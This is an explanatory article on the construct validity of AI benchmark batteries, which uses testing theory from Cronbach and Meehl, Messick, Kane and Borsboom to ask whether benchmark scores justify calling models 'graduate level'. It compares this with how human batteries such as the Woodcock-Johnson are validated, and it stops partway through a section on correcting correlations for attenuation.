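# Construct validity of AI benchmark batteries, and whether they support comparisons with human graduates

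## From a test score to "graduate level"

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory justify treating a test score as a measure of an attribute that cannot be observed directly, such as reasoning ability. Psychologists and educational researchers developed the idea for tests of people. It now matters for artificial intelligence because developers, researchers and journalists describe AI systems by their results on sets of tests, and often compare the systems with graduates.

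When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Fortune (2025) reported much the same remark alongside the company's account of strong benchmark results. Altman was giving an impression from conversation, which is hard for others to check. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, bases its comparison on scores. Its summary of the 2026 AI Index puts the leading models at or above human level on "PhD-level science questions". R&D World reports the Index's figures for one such set of questions, GPQA, on which models scored 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for expert human validators.

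Whether figures like these justify the word "graduate" is a question about measurement, and it needs a few terms from the theory of testing.

### The basic terms

An item is one question or task, such as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" A test is a collection of items with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as forty chemistry questions at one point each. A battery is a set of tests. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* adds that testers usually give the tests as a unit and scale the scores so that they can be compared or combined. A school-leaver who sits papers in reading, algebra and chemistry in one week, and receives three scores on a common scale, has taken a battery.

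In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, such as 500 physics problems with an answer key, that many systems attempt. (In schools, a "benchmark assessment" is a test that teachers give at intervals during a course.) A benchmark corresponds to a test, and several benchmarks together correspond loosely to a battery. People who take a battery normally all take the same tests, but AI models often have scores on different benchmarks because evaluators rarely run every model on every benchmark.

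A score of 34 out of 40 means little until it is compared with other people's scores. The people used for that comparison are called the norm group. If 34 is higher than the scores of 80% of final-year chemistry students, it has a percentile rank of 80 in that group, but it might have a percentile rank of 20 among professional chemists. When someone compares an AI system with "graduates", the graduates are the norm group, and how informative the comparison is depends on which graduates are chosen.

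Reliability is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. Scores of 71 and 72 by one student on two equivalent vocabulary tests taken a day apart suggest a more reliable test than scores of 55 and 80 would, though two results are limited evidence. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, treats chance differences between versions of a test, and between the people who mark it, as error. Language models raise the same issue, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of reasoning tasks, word problems about simple tables and logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. A group of models averaged roughly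 83% on both sets, but they answered individual table problems more consistently than individual arguments, a difference not visible in the averages. Reliability is not enough by itself, since a spelling test may give very consistent scores and still be a poor measure of chemistry.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines it as an index of linear relationship that runs from −1 to +1. Suppose five students score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in physics and, in the same order, 55, 60, 65, 85 and 85 in mathematics. The correlation is 0.95, so you could guess the mathematics scores fairly well from the physics scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It cautions that models released years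 apart will fall into the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises such figures.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistician introduces to account for people's scores. If the same pupils tend to do well at vocabulary, summary-writing and comprehension, one latent variable may account for the pattern, and the researcher may name it "reading ability". That name is an interpretation, because the statistics would fit exactly as well if the researcher had named it "years spent in an English-speaking school". Deciding between the two requires other evidence.

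### How a language model gets a score

To test a language model, an evaluator sends it the items as text and passes each written answer to a grader. The grader may be a person, a short program that looks for the right letter, or another language model. Automated testing of this kind is common. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) suggests it particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that it cannot meet every objective.

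An evaluator has many choices to make in running and scoring a test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, publishes its choices in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It gives the model instructions but no worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to 0 for most models and to 0.6 for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It mostly counts first attempts, a rule known as pass@1. When it gives a model the same item several times, it averages over all the attempts. For example, each model attempts one set of 40 hard science problems five times, and its score is the share of those 200 attempts that are correct.

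Some items are very different from exam questions. In the company's largest test of office work, a model spends up to 500 turns working with the files of a simulated business project and running commands on an isolated computer. It then submits documents that other language models judge. This score measures the combined performance of the model and the software around it, which evaluators call the harness.

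A model's score can change with the settings used to test it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that results from a prompt that suits a model badly are little evidence of what the model could do with a better one. A score of 90 therefore describes how the model performed under particular settings.

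### How several scores become one

The simplest way to combine results is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index groups nine evaluations into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, for a total of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but quite different strengths.

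A score of 26 does not mean that the model got 26% of the questions right, because the score averages proportions of correct answers together with rescaled ratings. The office-work test produces an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. Other defensible weights and conversions would give different totals and perhaps a different ranking of models.

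The second way is to estimate a latent variable. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that draws on 41 benchmarks to place models on one scale of "general capability", following a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The central formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes over from educational testing, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on the benchmark with the shallower slope and 25% on the steeper one, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Nobody knows C, D or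 α beforehand, so a computer estimates them together from all the available results, looking for values under which the models' actual scores would be likely. The method works even if models were tested on different benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad underlying capability. The comparison can mislead, because an IQ of 130 places a person relative to a norm group of other people, while Epoch AI's scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI states that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves. Since the scale is defined without human results, placing graduates on it requires data about graduates from another source.

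### The claim and its five steps

Suppose an AI system scores 90 on a battery and graduates score 70, and someone concludes that the system has at least the broad ability of a graduate. The system clearly scored higher, but the conclusion goes well beyond that and depends on five further propositions.

Calling a test score "graduate level" first requires that the items represent the domain and that the score is accurate. A "science" battery of multiple-choice physics questions leaves out most of science. The answer key may contain errors, or the items may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. A comparison with graduates depends on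 accuracy across the wider set.

The second step is that one number can stand for a broad ability. If the system's 90 is an average of 100 in three subjects and 60 in a fourth, "broad ability" is a doubtful description of it, and the average alone doesn't show the weak subject.

The third step is to assume that a score means the same for a model as for a person. A chemistry graduate who can name the right reagent has usually also spent time in a laboratory, so an employer can infer a good deal from the answer. A model may have learned the name from text, so the same correct answer may come with different other abilities.

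The fourth step assumes that the human figure comes from graduates tested under comparable conditions. But the graduates may have been tested outside their own subject, or without notes and under a time limit while the system had tools and several attempts. The average alone can also mislead. If four out of ten graduates score 91 and the other six score 56, their average is 70, but a system that scores 90 still does worse than four of them.

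Step 5 is that the ability carries over to what graduates do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term "external validity" for whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. Benchmark questions have known answers, and graduates spend little of their working lives on such questions.

Good evidence for one step cannot make up for a lack of evidence at another. A large and carefully chosen sample of graduates does not help if the answer key is wrong. But if only the second and fifth steps fail, the narrower claim that the system outperformed graduates on these particular tests may still be true, and that can be well worth knowing.

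The Network's own guidance is similarly modest. It advises evaluators to define beforehand what they mean to measure, and its example of a well-defined target is "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions". This target is about answering questions, so a claim about it needs little more than the first step. The guidance expressly excludes the interpretation of results, so readers of the score have to work through the remaining steps themselves.

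### Three meanings of "graduate level"

Much of the trouble comes from people using "graduate level" in three different ways. It can describe questions written at the level of a graduate course, a system's performance when it does as well as people with degrees, or a system's competence to do the work those people do.

Taking a test of graduate-level questions does not show that a system performs at graduate level. Random guessing among four options gets about a quarter of a multiple-choice test right, however advanced the questions are, and a system might score 30% where graduates score 80%. Comparing a system with graduates requires testing graduates too. The level that question writers assign may not even be a good guide to difficulty. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, had been for 22 language models. The questions that their writers had labelled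 as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may have been unreliable even for people. Either would make it hard to infer a system's level of ability from the label.

Answering graduate-level questions correctly does not imply competence at graduate work. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) places models ahead of experts on GPQA but well behind them on PaperArena, one of the benchmarks it uses for end-to-end scientific research tasks. The best AI agent scored 38.8% on PaperArena, while PhD experts scored 83.5%. That agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap does not show what systems can do today. The agent's model also may not be the one that scored 93% on GPQA. The results do show that, even within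 one generation, models can succeed on hard science questions and still fall far short of experts on research tasks.

People also disagree about what the competence would consist of. The blog post *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a response to Altman's remark, proposes the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field, rather than knowledge of facts, which anyone can look up. An employer might care more about whether the work arrives on time and contains no serious mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes named after professions and fields, which weight capabilities by how often they appear in the tasks of each. The company's Finance & Accounting Index gives 30% to the office-work test described above and 25% to business knowledge. These weights make the total more relevant to accountancy than an all-purpose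 average would be, but it is still a combination of benchmark scores. One can find out whether a system with a higher total keeps better accounts only by checking the accounts it produces.

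## What it means for a test to be valid

Specialists in testing disagree about what it means for a conclusion drawn from a test score to be valid. Some treat validity as a property of a test, others as a property of the claims people make from its scores. They also disagree about whether an ability has to be something real in the test-taker before anyone can measure it. Whether a system that scores 90 on a test where graduates average 70 has been shown to have a graduate's broad ability depends partly on these questions.

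The closest thing to an official definition of validity is in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies have published jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. It defines validity as how far evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016). Under this definition, a test is valid only for particular interpretations and uses of its scores. A chemistry exam may support the claim that a candidate knows undergraduate chemistry without supporting the claim that she would run a laboratory well, and each claim needs its own evidence. The definition leaves open what an attribute such as reasoning ability is and how to tell whether a test measures it.

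### Constructs as places in a network

Before 1955, psychologists commonly validated a test by correlating its scores with an outcome they wanted to predict, called the criterion, or by showing that its items were a fair sample of some body of content. Both methods work for a typing test, because an employer can compare the scores with how fast people type at work, and people agree on what typing consists of. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with attributes such as anxiety, for which no outcome or body of content is accepted as an adequate measure or definition.

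Psychologists can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Early users of the Binet scale, an intelligence test for children, valued it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl observe that by 1955 a psychologist who measured a child's IQ at 135 would trust the score even if three teachers called the child stupid, and would try to find out what had affected the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinions. They compare this with the history of the thermometer. People started from what felt hot or cold, found that a column of mercury gave more regular results, and eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why.

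They proposed defining a construct by the laws in which it takes part, and called the whole system of laws a nomological network. A law may connect two observable things, a construct and something observable, or two constructs, but at least some of the laws must involve observations. The laws can be statistical, such as "anxious students tend to sweat more when they hear that they have failed". Learning more about anxiety means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more precise.

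Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary Test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can object that it may measure academic ambition. Further results then become relevant. X correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety would predict all of these results, and the near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a test of ambition should have correlated with vocational aims.

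The method can also roughly estimate how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, at least 36% of the variation probably does reflect creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl expected further studies to narrow such ranges.

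To apply this account to the system that scored 90, we would first have to state what else should be true of a test-taker with a graduate's broad ability. The theory might be that people who do well on the battery also learn unfamiliar procedures quickly and notice mistakes in their own work. If the system also does these things, that supports the claim that it has this ability; otherwise, either the battery or the theory is flawed. The two averages alone can't settle the claim, because they are only one relation in a network that nobody has described.

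People who start from different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The second may conclude from a study that a test measures aggressiveness, while the first concludes from the same study that it does not. People who define "broad ability" differently can disagree in the same way about whether a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl also admitted that psychology's networks were sketchy, and that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was.

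Later practice often fell short even of that sketch. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. This criticism applies more to psychologists' habits than to the theory. Strauss and Smith (2009), in *Construct Validity*, defend the approach as a way of improving measures and theories together, since each test of a predicted relation bears on both. But when a prediction fails, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the measure or the theory needs repair.

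### Validity as an argument

The psychologist Samuel Messick moved the emphasis from the construct to what people infer from scores and do with them. He set out this view in 1989 and restated it in a 1995 article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. The article defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. This judgement covers the test's content, its relation to other measures and the social consequences of using it. Messick kept the nomological network, the theorised relations among constructs and observable measures, and treated the consequences as part of it.

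Messick names two ways in which a score can mislead. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a "chemistry" test does if it includes no practical work. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam uses such difficult English that good historians with weak English fail. It can also make a test too easy. Messick gives the example of a sight-reading exercise in which the musician already knows the piece. A language model whose training data included the test questions is in much the same position.

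Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgement. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers defined to include communication. Judgement is also needed when practice raises a score. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, who held that the rise is genuine if coaching also improves a pupil's thinking in school, but that the test is a poor measure of thinking if only the score improves. Similarly, if a model's chemistry score rises after extra training, an evaluator could check whether the model also gets better at planning experiments.

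Michael Kane developed a procedure for validating interpretations of test scores, which he set out most fully in his 2013 article *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The person making a claim writes down every inference that leads from the test-taker's answers to the claim, then looks for evidence for and against each one. The inferences are usually scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, in that order.

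Scoring converts the system's answers into a score of 90, and generalisation extends that result to a score of roughly 90 on all items of the same kind. Suppose the battery has 100 items, drawn at random from a large pool the system has never seen. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points, so the system's score on the whole pool probably lies between 84 and 96, and its lead over the graduates' 70 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the items were in the system's training data, this calculation does not hold, and adding more items of the same kind would not fix it.

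Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the pool of items to performance outside the test, such as designing an experiment. A larger sample of exam questions does little to support this inference, which needs evidence about experiments. Decision is the step from the claim to an action, such as assigning the system work that a graduate would do, and it depends on the consequences of mistakes and who would bear them.

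The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that Kane compares the chain to a bridge that can fail at a single span. The system's score of 90 may support the claim that it answers questions of this kind better than these graduates do, but without evidence about work outside the test, the score does not show that the system has a graduate's broad ability. The same score may therefore give a publisher a sound argument for using the system to draft answers to exam questions, but give a research laboratory only a poor argument for using it.

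Some critics want to separate the meaning of a score from its use. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what it should and whether people ought to use the test for a given purpose. Suppose the system's 90 reflects knowledge of chemistry, and a firm that relies on it stops training junior chemists. Under Cizek's division, the firm's decision may be bad, but it doesn't change what the score means. Shepard defends the joint definition in the *Standards*, arguing that people design tests for particular uses, so validity research has to examine whether a test is adequate for its purpose.

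Cizek's distinction between what a score means and how it is used is useful when the meaning can be stated without mentioning a use. That is difficult with "graduate level". An employer is likely to read the phrase as a claim about performance at work, so evidence about that performance bears on what the phrase means as well as on whether to rely on it.

### The attribute as a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, validity is a fact about the instrument, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. A thermometer is valid for temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, and it was valid before anyone had a theory of heat. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom,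 Cramer and colleagues (2009) add that working researchers and textbook writers already think this way when they call a test valid if it measures what it should.

A score can predict well without meeting this requirement. Among children aged five to eleven, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size is not a valid measure of reading, because learning to read does not make feet grow. Borsboom and colleagues can reject it for that reason alone. Cronbach and Meehl could also reject it, but they would need another observation, such as the lack of any correlation among children of the same age.

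Suppose, similarly, that a firm compares 30 AI models and finds that their battery scores correlate 0.9 with the quality of their laboratory reports. Kane's procedure would support using the battery to choose a model for writing reports, as long as the future models and reports resemble those in the study. On the network account, the correlation is good evidence that the battery measures scientific ability, but more evidence is needed. For Borsboom and colleagues, the correlation does not establish what the battery measures. Models trained for longer may have memorised more exam answers and, separately, learned to write better reports. The scores would then predict report quality without measuring reasoning.

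The verdicts can also differ the other way round. Suppose reasoning ability is a real property of the models and determines their scores, but psychologists have the wrong theory of how reasoning relates to memory. The battery is then valid on the causal account, but someone who relies on the network will doubt it because the results do not match the theory, and someone who follows Kane will withhold the claim until better evidence arrives.

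Comparing the system with graduates raises the demand further, because reasoning would have to produce the scores of both. If the graduates worked out their answers and the system recalled them, a lead of 20 points is not a lead in reasoning. (Psychometricians study a statistical form of this requirement under the name measurement invariance.)

The causes of a score are hard to establish, so a critic can object that the causal definition gives testers little guidance. A defender can answer that a patient either has measles or does not, whatever the doctor is able to find out, and that the difficulty of diagnosis is no reason to redefine the disease. Researchers can also test causal claims by studying how test-takers arrive at their answers. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to concentrate on this process rather than on correlations with other attributes.

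Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal account and Kane's as complementary, because the causal account explains what validity is and Kane's explains how people can come to know about it. This division seems sensible for tests of people, but it is harder to maintain for language models because nobody has shown that a model has the kind of attribute the causal account requires.

### The case for networks in testing language models

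That doubt is central to a separate paper by one of the two philosophers, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026). The paper begins with what people understand by a word such as "reasoning". When they hear that a colleague reasons well, they expect her to cope with a mathematical problem or a complicated legal case, and probably to have a good memory and broad knowledge too. They expect the same of a model with a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark. Researchers who use the word therefore need evidence that the benchmark justifies these expectations, and they need an account of validity to know what evidence to look for.

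The next premise is that the causal account demands too much. It is at least plausible that reasoning in people corresponds to some biological or cognitive mechanism. But Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have the ability to reason, beyond behaving as though it did, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims more.

Freiesleben considers three ways a defender of the causal account might respond to that burden. The first is to appeal to interpretability research, which studies the components inside models that produce their behaviour. He replies that this research has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow matters, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers, and nothing so convincing for reasoning. The second is to accept that nobody can measure capabilities in models and use the word only for people. He thinks this is too restrictive,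 because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The third is to say that a model's capability simply is its behaviour. But success on one kind of task does not cause success on another, so this gives up the causal claim and leaves something very like a network of correlations.

Freiesleben has a different objection to Messick and Kane. Their approach offers much advice on justifying inferences but little on what reasoning is, though he likes that it avoids the question of whether reasoning exists in a model. Kane himself holds that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. Freiesleben argues that clarifying the construct should come first while people still dispute what "reasoning" means for a model. The network account clarifies the construct without requiring anyone to show that it exists inside the model, and he concludes that this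 account is the best framework available.

The premise about causes is open to challenge. If nobody can show that a model possesses reasoning, a defender of the causal account can simply decline to claim that it does, and the lack of evidence hardly seems a reason to adopt a definition that makes the claim easier to support. Freiesleben's reply appeals to usefulness, which is fair for engineers who want to predict what a model will do next. It helps less with the comparison to graduates, because people who make that comparison often mean that the system has the same abilities graduates have.

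Kane's procedure can include a nomological network as a step if claims about theoretical constructs need one, and Freiesleben accepts that the two approaches can be combined. The remaining dispute with Kane is about where researchers should start.

Freiesleben would have researchers describe the network before they write any benchmark. They would list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and build a benchmark for each. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should give closely correlated scores. The reasoning score would be a weighted average over the tasks. Finally, the researchers would check that it correlates with scores for related capabilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it), and does not correlate with scores for capabilities the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence.

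When the results contradict the network, either the benchmarks or the network may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. His example of a conflict is a model with an extremely high reasoning score and a very low working-memory score. One such model is a reason to doubt that the two go together, but the scores could still be highly correlated across many models. A fair check therefore needs scores from many models, preferably released at about the same time to limit the effect of release dates that Epoch AI warns about.

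Borsboom and colleagues object to networks in general. They doubt that relations alone can identify more than a few psychological terms, and Freiesleben quotes their remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". He replies that networks for models can be much richer, because running another benchmark on a model is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of different tests. Researchers would then have more correlations, but they would still need a theory of which ones to expect. Freiesleben's stronger reply is that an ability that causes the scores should leave a pattern of correlations, so a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition for such a cause. If no such cause exists, he claims only that the vocabulary of human psychology is partly justified.

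### A network borrowed from people

Freiesleben starts from the network in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a leading theory of how human cognitive abilities relate to one another. He concedes that nobody has established that the relations in this theory hold in language models. He recommends it anyway because it is well supported for people and keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what readers will understand by the word. He expects that the network for language models may eventually have to differ from the human one.

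This is a serious problem for comparing models with graduates. On the network account, as Freiesleben himself says, revising the network changes the meaning of the construct. Suppose researchers find that reasoning and working memory go together in people but not in models, and they revise the network to fit models. "Reasoning" would then mean something slightly different from what it means when a psychologist tests a graduate, and a model's 90 and a graduate's 70 would be scores on different constructs with the same name. If the researchers keep the human network instead, "reasoning" means the same thing for both, but the evidence counts against applying it to models.

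Cronbach and Meehl offer a possible way to compare people and language models even if the two need different tests. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways, because one theory covers both. A theory of reasoning that covered people and language models would allow the same kind of comparison. If only some of its laws held for both, such as those for deductive reasoning, that might be enough for a claim limited to deductive reasoning.

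### Making the claim smaller

Freiesleben and Zezulka's paper, which first appeared in October 2025, follows Kane more closely. They treat a benchmark score as a measurement that supports an inference only when combined with further assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions and I is the inference. In their approach, a researcher states the inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

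Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs that image-recognition systems sort into 1,000 categories. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many took this as progress in recognising images generally. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test in 2019 with new photographs collected in a similar way, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other studies also found that rankings carried over to new sets of images better than scores did.

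ImageNet's scoring also raised doubts. About a fifth of the photographs could reasonably have had more than one label. The official rule counted a system as correct if the right label was among its five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which systems classify images better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a system will be right.

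This matters for comparisons with people, which depend on the scores themselves. If a model scores 90 and graduates score 82, a 12-point drop on fresh questions would put the model behind the graduates, even if the ranking of models stayed the same. But the fresh questions might also be harder for the graduates, just as the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet suspected that their new photographs were harder for the systems. Giving the same new questions to both groups would solve this problem.

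For claims about capabilities such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions taken from Kane. A theory must explain the construct and its relations to other constructs, and the test data must represent the behaviour that the theory links to the construct. They consider both hard to meet, because researchers do not know how language models arrive at their answers or whether the process is comparable to human thought. They also agree with other researchers that one should not simply give models tests designed for people.

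Salaudeen and colleagues reach a similar position in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which proposes a framework for organising AI evaluation around the claim the evaluator wants to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this framework as closely related to their own. In a separate paper, Freiesleben places it in the tradition of Messick and Kane and notes that it uses networks for the more complex constructs. Claiming that a system reasons as well as graduates therefore requires a theory of reasoning, which is not needed to claim that the system answers questions of a certain kind more accurately than they do.

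## How a test battery for people is validated

The Woodcock-Johnson is an American battery that psychologists use to test thinking, language and school learning in people from early childhood to old age. Its publisher documents the tests' development in some detail. *WJ IV Technical Abstract* (LaForte, McGrew and Schrank, 2014) describes the fourth edition, and *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes the fifth.

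The developers of the fourth edition followed the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which recognise five sources of validity evidence. *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure* lists them as a measure's content, how people respond to it, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it. Testers study content and responses mainly by examining items and watching people answer them. They analyse internal structure and relations to other variables statistically, which requires many test-takers. Evidence about consequences comes last because it depends on how people use the scores. For example, it can include whether pupils who receive extra help because of a low score benefit from it.

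### Defining the abilities and planning the content

The design of the fifth edition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben would borrow for language models. The theory divides cognitive ability into broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), processing speed and comprehension-knowledge, which includes vocabulary. Fourteen main tests cover seven of these abilities, with two tests for each. A separate set of tests covers reading, writing, mathematics and spoken language.

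After choosing a theory, the developers had to decide what each ability included. The fourth edition's main tests of fluid reasoning included a task that gave people help or feedback as they worked. The new tests give no such help, in line with a recommendation to measure reasoning at least partly without it. The developers also made the spatial tests more demanding, because researchers had suggested that the usual tests captured basic visual skills but missed the complex visual thinking that scientists and engineers need. The developers were trying to reduce what Messick called construct underrepresentation.

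Auditory processing, which includes recognising and manipulating the sounds in words, no longer counts towards the general score. Users of the fourth edition had noted that weak auditory processing pulled that score down, and the developers found that the field lacked a shared framework for understanding the ability. Because the meaning of "general intellectual ability" depends partly on which abilities the plan includes, someone with weak auditory processing might get a higher general score on the fifth edition than on the fourth without having changed.

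### Trying out items and studying the answers

Developers write more questions than they need and try them out. For example, 300 people might attempt 60 draft vocabulary questions for a test that will contain 30. A question that 98% of them answer correctly does little to distinguish one person from another. If 60% of the weakest third answer a question correctly but only 40% of the strongest third do, the question is probably ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. The developers would drop or rewrite both questions.

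This work continues after publication, because items go out of date and test-takers may learn them. Each new edition of the Woodcock-Johnson drops old items and adds new ones. The fourth edition had three parallel forms of its main achievement tests, so that examiners did not have to keep reusing the same questions.

A question can have good statistics and still measure the wrong thing. According to *Validity Evidence of the eHealth Literacy Questionnaire (eHLQ) Part 2*, evidence about response processes concerns whether people in different groups and formats interpret items as the developers intended. Testers can gather this evidence by asking people to think aloud as they work. On a puzzle about rotating shapes, one person might work out the rule of rotation, while another notices that only one option has the right number of dots. Both answer correctly, but only the first has used the reasoning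 the item was meant to test. A dozen interviews may be enough to find such a shortcut, and the developers can then remove it by changing the options. They have reason to repeat the interviews when the format changes, as when the fifth edition moved most tests from paper to a tablet.

### Checking reliability and internal structure

The next step is to estimate how much of a score is chance. If many people take a test twice, the correlation between their two sets of scores is one estimate of its reliability. Testers can also compare scores on two halves of the same test. Reliability gives the typical size of the error in one person's score:

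standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around the average, and many ability tests set it at 15 points. With a reliability of .90, the standard error is 15 × √.10, or about 4.7 points, so a person who scores 110 could plausibly have a true level from 101 to 119. With a reliability of .70, the range is 94 to 126.

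The difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score, because it contains the errors of both while much of what the tests share cancels out. If two tests each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .60, the reliability of the difference is (.80 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .50. Studies of real batteries find the same problem. On the fifth edition of the Wechsler scale for children, full-scale IQ correlated above .80 across two testings, but the differences among a child's subtest scores had an average stability of only .26. An examiner who reports that a child is "strong in reasoning but weak in memory" may therefore be describing a pattern that would disappear on a second testing, even though the total score would barely change.

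Internal structure is the pattern of correlations among the items and tests in a battery. If the content plan is right, two tests of processing speed should correlate more closely with each other than with a test of vocabulary. Researchers usually examine the pattern with factor analysis, which estimates how many latent variables are needed to account for it. Developers can then use the results to revise the plan. The fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson had a single score for long-term retrieval, but after 15 to 20 years of factor-analytic research the developers split it into one score for storing new information and another for recalling information quickly.

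### Comparing the test with other measures

If a new test measures reasoning, its scores should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent evidence). They should correlate less closely with scores on tests of things the theory treats as different from reasoning (discriminant evidence). A new "reasoning" test that correlated almost perfectly with a vocabulary test would fail, however closely it correlated with other reasoning tests.

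Chance errors lower these correlations, since errors on one test have nothing to do with errors on another. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

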